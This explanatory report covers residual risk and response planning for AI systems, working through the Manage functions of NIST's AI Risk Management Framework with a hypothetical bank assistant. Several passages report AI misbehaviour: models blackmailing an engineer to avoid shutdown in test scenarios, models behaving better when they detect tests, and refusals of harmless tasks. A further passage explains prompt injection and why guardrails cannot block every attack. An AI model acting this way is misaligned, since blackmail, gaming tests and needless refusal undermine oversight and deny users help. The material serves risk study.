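# Residual risk and response planning for AI systems

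## What residual risk is and why safeguards leave some behind

Residual risk is the risk that remains after an organisation has put safeguards in place. Engineers, insurers and auditors used the term long before anyone applied it to artificial intelligence (AI). For an AI system, it covers the harm the system can still do after its developer has trained it to refuse dangerous requests and filtered its inputs and outputs. No known safeguard eliminates this risk entirely. An organisation that deploys an AI system therefore has to decide whether it can accept the remaining risk, and what it will do when that risk turns into harm. A response plan records the second decision in writing, setting out who does what when the system fails and what triggers each action.

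Researchers have recently given this kind of planning more weight. The Singapore Consensus of July 2026 (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, argued that growing misuse and malfunction had shown that prevention alone was not enough. It made "societal resilience", the work of preparing society for failures and misuse, a main area of safety research.

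### The basic terms

Risk is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity, and the risk of a whole system is the sum of that product over all the ways it can fail. If a bank's chatbot misquotes a fee to one customer in a thousand, and each mistake costs $20, the risk is two cents per customer. The sum covers only the failures someone has listed, so it leaves out any harm that nobody thought of, however large.

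Inherent risk is the risk a system would pose with no safeguards. Risk treatment is what an organisation does about that risk. The bank can avoid the risk by not offering the chatbot, or by keeping it away from questions about fees. It can mitigate the risk with measures that make the error rarer or less harmful. It can transfer the risk through insurance or a contract that makes a supplier pay. Or it can accept the risk and carry on. Transfer changes who pays for the error but doesn't reduce the harm to a customer who was given the wrong fee.

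Residual risk is the risk that remains after treatment. Whether it is acceptable depends on the organisation's risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is prepared to bear. Ideally, the organisation should set that amount before it measures anything, because managers who choose a limit afterwards tend to set it just above the measurement. Laws in the European Union and some US states now also bear on this choice. The developer that builds a model and the deployer that puts it to use may be different companies with different views of what is tolerable.

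An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm or directly threatens it. A near-miss is an event that could easily have become an incident but did not. Published definitions differ on whether an event must cause harm to count as an incident. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), a presentation for In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investment firm that serves the US intelligence agencies, includes events with only "potential harm" to people or property. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), offers a working definition of misuse and malfunction incidents that covers only events that caused harm. A company that uses the narrower definition will record fewer incidents from the same system and may lose the warnings that near-misses provide.

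### Foreseeable failures, unforeseen failures and attacks

A foreseeable failure is of a kind that someone could reasonably have named before deployment, even if nobody intended it or knew when it would happen. For example, anyone who deploys a language model can foresee that it will sometimes state falsehoods with confidence. An unforeseen failure is of a kind that nobody named in advance. An organisation can write a specific response to a failure it has named, such as a procedure for refunds and corrections, but for other failures it can prepare only general means, such as a way to switch the system off and a person with the authority to do it. Once one company publishes an account of a novel failure, every other company can foresee it.

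An attacker deliberately looks for weaknesses in the safeguards, repeats whatever works and may pass it on, whereas ordinary users stumble on weaknesses at a fairly steady rate. Failure rates from ordinary traffic are therefore a poor guide to what an attacker can achieve. Attacks can be familiar or novel, and even a familiar kind can take a new form. Security teams know to expect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, but they cannot know every form it will take.

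At a NIST workshop on May 14, 2026, Raunak and Cihon proposed sorting incidents by the role AI plays in them. In an "AI cybersecurity incident", an adversary compromises an AI system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, for instance by stealing the model or poisoning its training data. In an "AI-induced incident", an AI system's use or failure causes harm without any breach of its own security. This category includes both malfunctions, such as invented facts or flattery that encourages a user's delusions, and deliberate misuse, such as a criminal's use of a model to help make a biological weapon. The division follows the kind of guidance responders need. NIST planned to update its existing cybersecurity practices for attacks on AI and to make separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction.

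This division has held, but NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November 2 bulletin on the workshop's findings, adds "unintended actions" to misuse and malfunction. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term US agencies have used since autumn 2026 in the kinds of documents where they previously used "AI". It implies no particular level of ability.) The addition suits AI agents, which pursue a goal through a series of their own actions and sometimes take a significant step that no one asked for. Under *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), joint guidance from NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, such a step can count as a "control incident" only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it, which separates it from an attack.

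Attackers caused few of the AI incidents reported in the media up to 2021. Brennen reports an analysis by In-Q-Tel and the firm BNH.AI of 169 such incidents from 1988 to 2021. About 160 of them (95%) were unintentional, meaning that they involved no attacker. This figure should not be used as a current rate, because the series ends before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made capable language models widely available, and because press reports are likely to favour failures that victims notice over thefts that stay hidden. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues describe a precipitous growth in misuse since then, above all in cyberattacks and sexual abuse material. Still, the count is a reason not to leave response planning entirely to the security team.

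### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an assistant holds 2 million conversations a day. Without safeguards, it would fail in 1 in 10,000 of them, for instance by giving a user dangerous medical advice. That makes 200 failures a day. The developer adds an input filter, which screens users' messages and stops 95% of those failures, leaving 10 a day.

The developer then adds an output filter, which screens the assistant's replies and in tests stops 90% of failures. If the two filters' errors are independent, the output filter also stops nine of the ten failures that the input filter missed, leaving one. But those ten passed the input filter because they were odd or ambiguous, and the output filter may well do worse on them for the same reasons. If it catches only 40% of them, six failures a day remain. The two filters together then stop 97% of failures, rather than the 99.5% expected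 if their errors were independent (1 − 0.05 × 0.10), and the residual risk is six times as large.

Six failures a day among 2 million conversations are also hard to find. Suppose that reviewers read a random 1% of conversations, or 20,000 a day, and recognise every failure they see. Each failure has a 1 in 100 chance of being in their sample, so on average about 100 occur before the reviewers see one, which takes about 17 days. There is also about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) that the sample misses 300 failures in a row, which would mean 50 days without a warning.

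The number of people harmed before reviewers see the first failure depends only on the sampling rate, so a better filter does not change it. If the output filter let through one failure a day instead of six, reviewers would still miss about 100 before they saw one, but over 100 days instead of 17. To reduce that number, the developer has to improve detection, so a plan that consists only of prevention is incomplete, however good the prevention is. If one in ten affected users pressed a button to report the problem, the first report would arrive after about ten failures, which would take less than two days at six failures a day.

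The failures continue after detection until someone stops them. Brennen observes that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system went wrong, and recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan before deployment. Containment is the first step of a response, and it means stopping the harm from spreading while its cause is still unknown. In the example, leaving the assistant running during a three-week investigation would result in 126 more failures.

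The example also treats all failures as equally severe, but real failures vary. If each of the six daily failures costs $50 to fix, the expected loss is $109,500 a year. A different system with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a single failure costing $109.5 million has the same expected loss. The assistant's operator will pay close to the average every year and can budget for it. The other operator will probably see no loss for decades, may come to regard the system as safe, and could then be bankrupted by one failure. An organisation that looks only at expected loss cannot distinguish the two systems. It needs a separate limit for the worst outcomes and a plan for them, even though they will probably never happen.

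### What testing misses

Tests cover only a sample of the ways people will use a system. Statisticians use a rule of thumb that if n random trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A system that gets through 10,000 test conversations without a failure could therefore still have a failure rate of 3 in 10,000. For the assistant above, that would be 600 failures a day, three times its inherent risk. Testers would need about a million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing even one of the failures that pass both filters.

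A test is also not usually a random sample of real use, and an average score can hide where the failures are. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026), measured this for 18 models. It used 544 tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The tasks form 136 families of four close variants, and each model attempted every task six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers used the six attempts to estimate how often a model would answer all four variants correctly on four runs each, which requires sixteen correct answers out of sixteen. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure.

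If errors fell at random, a model with 97% accuracy would get sixteen answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. The actual figure is higher because errors cluster. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong on all six attempts. Among the twelve best models, most families with any failure had failures on only one of their four variants. So a tester who sees good answers to three versions of a request has learned less than it seems about the fourth. Kelly and colleagues deliberately kept tasks that some model had already failed, so their percentages are not failure rates for everyday use. The finding that applies to planning is the gap between succeeding once and succeeding consistently.

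Models that can recognise a test make the problem worse. The February 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its measured risk will be lower than its actual risk, and more tests of the same kind will not correct the error.

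Even an accurate test describes a system, its users and its surroundings at only one moment. Afterwards, people find new uses for the system, deployers connect it to new tools, and the world drifts away from the model's training data, which engineers call data drift. The safety training of Anthropic's Claude 4 models shows how a safeguard can fall behind a change in use. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why these models sometimes did seriously harmful things in fictional test scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. They attribute the behaviour largely to the fact that nearly all the safety training consisted of chat conversations without tools. This training had been enough when models were used mostly for chat, but it did not prepare them to act safely as agents.

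Small shifts of this kind can have a large effect on residual risk, which depends on what a safeguard misses. If the input filter in the example drops from catching 95% of failures to 90%, the number that get through doubles from ten a day to twenty.

### What extra safeguards add and what they cost

Developers usually respond to an imperfect safeguard by adding another behind it. The second safeguard helps less if it misses the same things as the first, as the output filter in the example did. Kelly and colleagues found that models from competing companies tend to fail on the same prompts. In prompt families where at least three models failed, the hardest prompt accounted for 61% of the failed attempts on average, compared with 43% if each model's failures had fallen on a random prompt in the family. For example, 15 of the 18 models failed one variant of a spatial puzzle. That variant produced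 78 failures in 108 attempts, while the three other variants together produced 11. These tasks test perception and reasoning, so the figures can't be applied to filters that look for harmful content. But developers often use one language model to check another, and they have little reason to assume that the two will err independently.

A safeguard can also introduce a new risk. After the blackmail results, Anthropic's researchers trained models on dilemmas that resembled the test. In one experiment, about 10,000 examples of good behaviour reduced the rate of misconduct on the test from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values reduced it to about 3%. But this approach did not reduce misconduct on automated audits that did not resemble the training material. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without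 making it substantially rarer. A developer who relied on the test alone would have thought the residual risk was almost gone, and might have released the model with less supervision.

In other experiments, the researchers got better results by training a model on conversations in which it advised a user about an ethical dilemma. With 3 million tokens (the small units of text that models process) of these conversations, the model improved on the test as much as it did with about 85 million tokens of test-like material. It also did better on a broader audit. The experiments used older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models. Still, the results are a reason to judge a safeguard by evidence that wasn't used to build it.

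Removing the last of a risk may do more harm than the risk itself. Suppose the input filter in the example wrongly blocks 1% of harmless conversations. It then blocks about 20,000 of them a day to stop 190 failures, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the conversations it blocks would have gone wrong. A stricter setting would catch some of the ten failures that slip through, but it would also block many more harmless conversations. Real systems also refuse harmless requests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of attempts on the simple and innocuous tasks of Humanity's First Exam, and Kelly and colleagues calculate that these refusals lowered its consistency score from 67.4% to 63.0%.

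The trade-off is hardest to avoid where the same skill has both good and bad uses. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its parameters and the developer cannot recall it. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the increase.

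A likely explanation is that much of hacking is ordinary programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. To remove the rest of the hacking ability, Moonshot might have had to give up much of the coding ability that makes people want the model. Filtering the training data still has some value for an open-weight release, because Bengio and colleagues judge it to be the safeguard that is currently hardest for users to remove afterwards. A score of 81% also does not mean an 81% chance of harm, which would depend on who uses the model and how well the targets defend themselves.

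### The proof that NIST announced in June 2026

More and better engineering could reduce every one of these sources of risk, but NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev has argued on mathematical grounds that it can never eliminate the risk of attacks through prompts. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) extends to AI Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which showed that a finite set of mathematical rules cannot prove every true mathematical statement. NIST announced the proof on June 9, 2026, after its publication in *IEEE Security & Privacy*.

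Vassilev assumes that an organisation has a fixed policy on which prompts are unacceptable, and that a "checker", which stands for all the organisation's guardrails together, enforces the policy. The checker works only by computation. It receives a statement and a proposed proof, both as strings of symbols, and accepts the statement only if it is true and the proof is valid. In the ideal version of the argument, prompts may have any length and computing power is unlimited.

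The proof uses a form of Gödel's theorem that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. There are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, because an attacker can always make one longer by putting harmless text in front of it. For any large number n, the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n" is true of infinitely many of these prompts, because only finitely many programs have a length of n or less and each outputs at most one prompt.

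A search program could work through ever longer prompts and proofs until the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some prompt, then output that prompt and stop. The program consists of fixed code plus the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits (30 bits when n is one billion). If n is large enough, the whole program is much shorter than n bits. But if it ever stopped, it would output a prompt that only programs longer than n bits can output. That is a contradiction, so the program never stops, and the checker can never verify the statement for any prompt of which it is true.

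Vassilev gives a second theorem for real systems, which accept only prompts of limited length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, and in principle one could examine them all, but Vassilev argues that the length limits are now so high that no organisation has the resources to do so.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy of this kind. The theorem does not directly establish this, because the statement that the checker cannot verify is about the length of computer programs, not about whether a prompt violates the policy. A filter can block a prompt without proving anything about the shortest program that would output it. For example, a filter that blocked every prompt would let no attack through, although it would also make the system useless. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on another of Vassilev's arguments, that guardrails consist of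 finitely many rules while human language offers endless ways to disguise an intention. Vassilev also cites supporting research in which prompt attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time.

Even on its own terms, the proof shows only that some hostile prompts can get through. It does not establish how many there are, how long an attacker would need to find one, or how much damage would follow. It is equally consistent with a system that yields to one hostile prompt in ten and a system that yields to one in ten trillion. It gives attackers no method for finding such prompts, and it applies to a fixed set of rules, whereas defenders can keep changing theirs. It also has no direct bearing on failures without an attacker, which made up nearly all of the incidents in the In-Q-Tel count.

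The advice NIST attached to the announcement follows from the claim that no fixed defence is final. Organisations should employ "red teams" to search for new attacks before real attackers find them, and should continually update their guardrails with the results. They should also run their systems in a way that limits the damage and allows quick recovery when an attack succeeds. Vassilev's stated goal is to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford. No theorem can show whether a given system has reached that point, so it has to be measured.

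Many systems are probably far from such a limit. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues judge that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods, and they call for stronger incentives and accountability so that developers adopt them. Some residual risk is therefore risk that organisations knew how to treat but did not.

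## The Manage function of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (January 2023) is voluntary guidance for organisations that develop, deploy or use AI. It divides risk management into four functions. Under Govern, an organisation sets its policies and assigns responsibilities. Under Map, it works out how people will use a system and what could go wrong, and under Measure, it tests for those problems and tracks them. Under Manage, it uses the results to decide whether to go ahead with the system and how to treat each risk, and it responds when something fails.

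NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the chapter on the framework's four functions, lists 13 numbered outcomes for Manage, which NIST calls subcategories. Each describes how things should be in a well-run organisation. NIST says the actions under them are not a checklist or necessarily a sequence, and organisations may choose the ones that suit them. *Manage*, part of an online companion called the Playbook, explains each subcategory and suggests actions for it. In July 2024 NIST added the *Generative AI Profile* (NIST AI 600-1), which has further suggestions for systems that generate text, images and other content.

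### Whether to proceed and what to treat first

A hypothetical bank illustrates what these outcomes involve. It wants to deploy an assistant, built on another company's language model, to answer 100,000 customer questions about fees each month.

Under Manage 1.1, the bank determines whether the assistant serves its intended purpose and whether deployment should proceed. In the Playbook, NIST points out that AI may be the wrong solution for a business task and suggests formally weighing a system's risks against its benefits. It also suggests tracking both after deployment. If the bank approved the assistant after a trial with its own staff, for example, it should reconsider that decision once customers start asking questions that no employee would.

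The framework's one general rule about stopping is in NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the chapter that introduces the basic concepts. The chapter advises organisations to stop development and deployment safely when significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present. Work can resume once the organisation can manage the risk sufficiently. The chapter gives no threshold for "severe" or "catastrophic", so each organisation has to decide when the rule applies.

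Under Manage 1.2, an organisation ranks its documented risks by impact, likelihood and the resources or methods available to treat them. The last criterion is realistic, but it can put a cheap fix for a minor fault ahead of an expensive fix for a serious one. The Playbook partly addresses this under Manage 1.3, where NIST suggests giving priority to risks involving physical safety, legal liability, regulatory compliance and harm to individuals, groups or society. NIST also argues against trying to remove all risk, because an organisation that expects to prevent every failure may waste resources that its worst risks need.

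### Choosing a response

Manage 1.3 calls for planning and documenting a response to each high-priority risk. The response can be to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept the risk. In the Playbook, NIST suggests identifying the team and resources needed for the response, and storing the records securely where the people concerned can reach them.

Manage 1.3 does not rank the four options, so an organisation could accept every high-priority risk it has, provided that it planned and documented the decision. The Generative AI Profile is stricter. It suggests that organisations mitigate, transfer or avoid any risk that exceeds their tolerance, which leaves acceptance only for risks within it. For those smaller risks, it suggests documenting the trade-offs, the decision process and the relevant measurements. This is useful because organisations have much less reason to record the problems they leave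 alone than the ones they fix.

Risk transfer is still a weakness in the stricter version because it doesn't help the customers. If the assistant's errors exceeded the bank's tolerance, the bank could follow the advice just by persuading the developer to reimburse it for each error.

The Profile also mentions staged release, in which a developer or deployer gives a system to a small group before everyone else. If the bank began with 5% of its customers and its safeguards failed completely, a 2% error rate would produce 100 wrong quotes in the first month instead of 2,000. The error rate would be the same, but fewer customers would receive wrong quotes before the bank discovered the problem.

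### Two definitions of residual risk

Manage 1.4, the subcategory on residual risk, calls on organisations to document the risk that remains for end users and for "downstream acquirers", meaning those who buy or build on the system. The framework defines residual risk in two ways, which can lead to very different documentation.

In *Framing Risk*, NIST uses the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition of residual risk, "risk remaining after risk treatment". In Manage 1.4, NIST defines negative residual risks as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". Suppose the bank's assistant would misquote 2,000 fees a month without safeguards, at a cost of $20 each. The inherent risk is then $40,000 a month. If safeguards stop 95% of the errors, the residual risk by the ISO definition is $2,000 a month. On a literal reading of Manage 1.4, it is zero, because the bank has mitigated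 the risk.

Suppose the bank has also left a small risk of $500 a month untreated. The literal sum is $500, while the ISO figure is $2,500. A customer or auditor who saw only the $500 figure would learn about the risk the bank considered too small to treat, but not the one it considered serious.

NIST probably did not intend this. If "unmitigated risks" means the unmitigated part of every risk, the two definitions agree. The Playbook does not settle the matter. It describes residual risks as documented risks that an organisation chooses to accept or transfer, and suggests marking those that are "accepted, transferred, or subject to minimal mitigation". A 95% reduction is not minimal mitigation, so the remaining $2,000 would be marked only if the bank had formally accepted it. An organisation can avoid the problem by using the ISO definition and recording what remains of every risk after treatment.

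The choice also affects whether a system passes its safety evaluation. Under Measure 2.6, an organisation demonstrates that a system's residual negative risk does not exceed the organisation's risk tolerance. If a bank's tolerance were $1,000 a month, the same assistant with the same errors would pass using the literal sum and fail using the ISO figure.

Manage 1.4 covers the risk to buyers and users, so the remaining wrong quotes belong in the document even if the developer reimburses the bank for them.

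According to NIST, documenting residual risk should make the provider think through the dangers of deployment and should also inform users of what may happen to them. The Playbook's suggestions include a procedure for disclosing these risks, along with known limitations, conditions for safe operation and warning labels. Disclosure has to happen at each step in the supply chain because each party knows different things. When a bank uses another company's model, for example, the developer may know that the model sometimes misreads tables but has never seen the bank's price list, and the bank may know little about the model's training. The Generative AI Profile has no additional actions for Manage 1.4, even though many generative products depend on a model from another company.

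### Alternatives to AI and upkeep

Under Manage 2.1, an organisation reconsiders whether the task needs AI. It considers the resources needed to manage the risks, along with viable alternatives that do not use AI. NIST suggests examining manual and semi-automated methods and keeping a catalogue of past failed designs. For the bank, one alternative is a searchable price list, which cannot invent a fee, although customers may still look up the wrong account. If most fee questions are simple, the bank may get most of the benefit from the list and need the assistant only for the harder questions.

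This comparison should include the cost of supervision. A chatbot that replaces ten employees but needs six people to check its answers saves four salaries. An organisation that leaves those six people out of its plan will overstate the benefit, and may later cut supervision to recover the savings it promised.

Manage 2.2 covers the mechanisms that keep a deployed system useful. Performance can drift as users and circumstances change, so NIST suggests regular monitoring, feedback from users and affected groups, and rules that restrict a system's output in certain contexts, such as speed limits for autonomous vehicles. It also suggests reviewing how insurance policies, warranties and contracts transfer risk. A bank that counts on reimbursement should know before an incident whether its contract covers wrong answers or only outages.

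### Responding to an unknown risk

Everything so far concerns risks that an organisation has already identified. Under Manage 2.3, the organisation follows procedures to respond to and recover from a previously unknown risk "when it is identified", so the procedures can start only after someone has noticed the problem.

Most of the Playbook's suggestions for Manage 2.3 do not require anyone to predict the failure. NIST suggests monitoring systems continually, with the staff and metrics to support it, and checking regularly for drift and "decontextualization", roughly the use of a system outside the setting its designers had in mind. It also suggests having a procedure for capturing reports of harm, exploring a system's limits before and after problems arise, and establishing contingency processes that include a way to deactivate the system.

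Suppose the bank's assistant starts telling bereaved customers that they must personally repay a dead relative's debts, a failure nobody at the bank had listed. The check on fees would not catch it because no fee is involved, and reviewers who read only answers about fees would miss it too. A button for complaints of any kind could bring it to light, and a duty manager with authority to switch off the assistant for any reason could then stop it the same day. Both measures take much less work than building a separate safeguard for every imaginable mistake.

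NIST's suggestion to decommission systems that exceed risk tolerances is harder to apply, because an organisation cannot have set a tolerance for a harm it never considered. It can address this by setting limits on outcomes without specifying their causes. For example, the bank could decide to suspend the assistant whenever ten customers in a week report losing money because of it, whatever the assistant told them.

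The Generative AI Profile has a single action for Manage 2.3, which suggests that response plans cover the whole supply chain, including points of contact, contact information and a format for notifications. The Playbook has no such suggestion. Another deployer of the same model may be the first to notice a new failure. The bank will benefit only if that deployer tells the developer and the developer knows whom to call at the bank. The action also covers policies for detecting unanticipated uses, which can be an early sign that customers rely on a system for something nobody has tested.

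### Switching a system off and bringing it back

Under Manage 2.4, an organisation has the mechanisms and assigned responsibilities to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance or outcomes do not match its intended use. It can bypass the system with a substitute, disconnect part of it, or take all of it out of service. In the Playbook, NIST describes five situations in which this may be necessary:

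- The system has reached the end of its life.
- Its risks exceed the organisation's tolerance thresholds.
- Adequate mitigation is beyond the organisation's capacity.
- The feasible mitigations would not satisfy the law, regulations or accepted standards.
- Monitoring has revealed an approaching danger that the organisation cannot mitigate in time.

The last situation allows an organisation to act before anyone is hurt. This is difficult because the losses from a shutdown are immediate and visible, while the harm it prevents may never be seen. NIST suggests setting decision thresholds beforehand and reviewing them regularly. A manager who can point to a written threshold does not have to win an argument about lost revenue during an incident.

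A shutdown can also cause harm. If a hospital disconnected a system that schedules operations, patients could miss treatment. NIST therefore suggests planning backup systems and studying the upstream and downstream consequences, even for a temporary shutdown. The Generative AI Profile adds a communication plan that gives users the reasons for the shutdown, workarounds, alternative processes and a contact. The plan should also cover open-source models. If users have already downloaded a model, its developer may only be able to inform them.

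Organisations also need to preserve evidence. The Playbook suggests keeping material for forensic, regulatory and legal review and analysing the root cause of each shutdown. Engineers rushing to restore a service may overwrite the faulty configuration, which is the best evidence of what went wrong. Saving a copy before the repair takes little effort and preserves that evidence.

NIST suggests setting criteria for redeployment and retiring components that cannot meet them. The October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA include a similar step for agents, in which the operator verifies and strengthens containment before the agents resume work. Without written criteria, an operator may choose when to reopen a popular service based on pressure to restore it.

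### Models and components from other companies

Manage 3.1 extends these duties to third-party resources, and Manage 3.2 to pre-trained models that an organisation adapts for its own product. NIST suggests applying the organisation's own risk tolerance to them, monitoring them independently and decommissioning those that exceed it. It also describes irregular software releases, sparse documentation and incomplete change management as warning signs in a supplier.

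The bank in the example depends heavily on its supplier. If the supplier replaces the model with a version that reads tables less accurately, the bank's residual risk rises even though the bank has changed nothing, and its old test results no longer describe the system it uses. The bank can protect itself by requiring notice of new versions and repeating its tests before it adopts one.

In the Generative AI Profile, NIST suggests reassessing a third-party model after fine-tuning it (training it further on an organisation's own examples), after connecting it to a source of documents, and for uses that the initial tests did not cover. NIST also notes that access to the original model is useful. If the bank's tuned version misquotes fees and the original does not, the bank's fine-tuning is the likely cause.

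### Monitoring, improvement and telling people

The last three subcategories cover the period after deployment. Under Manage 4.1, an organisation carries out a monitoring plan that includes ways to receive input from users, let them appeal or override a decision, respond to incidents and manage changes. NIST suggests repeating evaluations after deployment and holding red-team exercises on a schedule. It also suggests sharing errors, near-misses and attack patterns with incident databases and with organisations that run similar systems.

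The first organisation to share in this way may attract bad publicity and lawsuits, while most of the benefit goes to others, including its competitors. A voluntary framework can recommend such sharing but cannot change these incentives.

Manage 4.2 calls for measurable improvements as part of system updates, with regular input from the people concerned. NIST notes that an improvement may be a change in business procedure rather than a technical change. For the bank, the best response to a cluster of wrong quotes might be to simplify a confusing price list. In the Profile, NIST suggests that organisations practise their response plans as well as follow them, and analyse each incident afterwards to find its root causes. A rehearsal can reveal, for example, that nobody can switch the system off when the only person with the password is away.

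Under Manage 4.3, the organisation communicates incidents and errors to the relevant people, including affected communities, and follows a documented process for tracking and recovery. In the Playbook, NIST suggests a database of errors, near-misses and incidents that holds the date of each report, the number of reports, an assessment of impact and severity, and the response. It also suggests a second database that records every change to the system, the reason for it, and how staff made, tested and deployed it.

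The two databases are most useful together. If reports of wrong quotes jump on a Tuesday and the second database shows that someone reformatted the price list on Monday, the bank has a probable cause within minutes. If it kept the conversations, it can also identify the customers who used the assistant in between and write to them. Without that record, it could only publish a general notice, which many of those customers would not read.

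The Profile uses the narrower kind of incident definition, which requires actual harm, such as injury, disrupted infrastructure, violations of rights or damage to property. However, NIST separately suggests recording near-misses. It also suggests assessing after each incident whether staff followed the response plan and whether the plan worked. In July 2024 NIST observed that no formal channels existed for reporting AI incidents, and it pointed organisations to sector-specific reporting rules, such as those for health data and autonomous vehicles.

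### A completed register entry

A risk register is a list of an organisation's risks. In *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a draft NIST guide from October, Witte (2026) explains how registers for technology risks can contribute to a risk profile of the whole enterprise. Senior leaders can then consider a faulty chatbot alongside the organisation's other risks. The following register entry applies the Manage subcategories to the hypothetical bank's assistant.

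| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The assistant quotes the wrong fee. Without safeguards, this would happen in 2,000 of 100,000 answers a month, at a cost of $20 each ($40,000). |
| Tolerance | No more than 200 wrong quotes a month. The board set this limit before testing began. |
| Treatment | Mitigation. The assistant looks up each fee in the bank's price list, and a separate check blocks any figure that is not on the list. |
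| What remains | About 100 wrong quotes a month ($2,000). Most are real fees for the wrong type of account, which the check cannot detect. |
| Who accepted it | The head of retail banking, on March 1, for six months. |
| Notice to users | "This assistant sometimes quotes the wrong fee. Please check the price list before you decide. If we misquote a fee, we will refund the difference." A button next to each answer lets customers report an error. |
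| Monitoring | Each week, reviewers compare a random sample of 1,000 fee answers with the price list. |
| Trigger for deactivation | Five or more wrong quotes in a weekly sample, or any single misquote of more than $1,000. The duty manager switches off fee answers within an hour, without waiting for an explanation. |
| Fallback service | The assistant gives customers a link to the price list and the number of the call centre, where 20 extra trained staff are available. |
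| Criteria for redeployment | The team has found and recorded the cause. The assistant makes no more than 12 errors on 10,000 new test questions. The head of retail banking approves its return, and it serves only 5% of customers for the first week. |

The acceptance has a named owner and an expiry date, which fits the outcome in Govern 2.3 that executive leaders take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. After six months, the head of retail banking has to look at the current error rate and decide again whether to accept the risk. Without an expiry date, the acceptance could stay in force after the manager had left and the approved version of the assistant had been replaced.

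The trigger is a compromise between false alarms and delay. At the normal rate of one wrong quote in 1,000, a weekly sample contains five or more errors only about once in five years. If the rate rises tenfold, the trigger has about a 97% chance of going off in the first week. If the rate rises only to three in 1,000, or 300 errors a month, the assistant exceeds the bank's tolerance, but the trigger would take more than five weeks on average to go off. The bank could add a second trigger based on the total over several weeks. The separate limit of $1,000 covers a rare but expensive mistake, which would not show up in an average.

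The fallback also needs enough capacity. The assistant answers about 3,300 fee questions a day. If half of those customers phoned the bank instead and each call took five minutes, the calls would add nearly 140 hours of work a day, enough to occupy about 20 people. Only giving customers the call centre's number would prevent a few wrong answers but create very long queues.

The test for redeployment allows some errors because even a properly repaired assistant will make them, and requiring a perfect score would almost always keep it out of service. An assistant with a true error rate at the bank's limit of two in 1,000 would have only about a 4% chance of passing, while one whose rate was back to one in 1,000 would pass about 79% of the time. The test questions have to be new, since engineers may have used the old ones to make the repair.

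### The objection that the framework sets no limit

One objection to the framework is that an organisation can follow it on paper and remain dangerous. The 13 Manage subcategories set no maximum level of risk and no deadline, and NIST states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance".

Suppose a second bank deploys the same assistant with no safeguards and sets its tolerance at 2,500 wrong quotes a month. The assistant gives 2,000, so its residual risk is within the tolerance, as Measure 2.6 requires. The bank documents its decision to accept the risk under Manage 1.3 and informs its customers under Manage 1.4. Its paperwork is much the same as the first bank's, but its customers receive twenty times as many wrong quotes.

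NIST replies that tolerance depends on context. An error rate that is harmless in film recommendations could be deadly in drug doses. Tolerances also change with technology, policy and social norms. NIST therefore tells organisations to follow the existing rules of their sector, and to define a "reasonable" tolerance where there are none. In banking, for example, a framework from the OCC (2026), a US bank regulator, guides examiners in evaluating banks' use of AI, including in customer service, and offers an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. An examiner would have grounds to question the second bank's limit of 2,500, even though NIST's framework does not rule it out.

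This reply is convincing only on why NIST did not choose a number. Whatever the context, NIST could have suggested that organisations safeguard their own choice by publishing their tolerance, justifying it to an outsider and leaving it unchanged once testing begins. Map 1.5 does call on organisations to determine and document their tolerance, and most users would reach Map before Measure, but they may carry out the functions in almost any order. In the Playbook, NIST also suggests that they regularly review their tolerances and recalibrate them in light of monitoring. That is sensible when monitoring reveals a harm more serious than expected, but it also lets a bank raise its limit from 200 to 400 after counting 300 errors.

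The reply also doesn't address whose risk tolerance counts. The bank sets the limit, but its customers are told the wrong fees and may act on them. The framework gives users information and opportunities for feedback, but no power to reject the risk. That may be enough for a customer who can easily change banks, but someone whose benefits claim was wrongly refused by an AI system cannot take it to another government.

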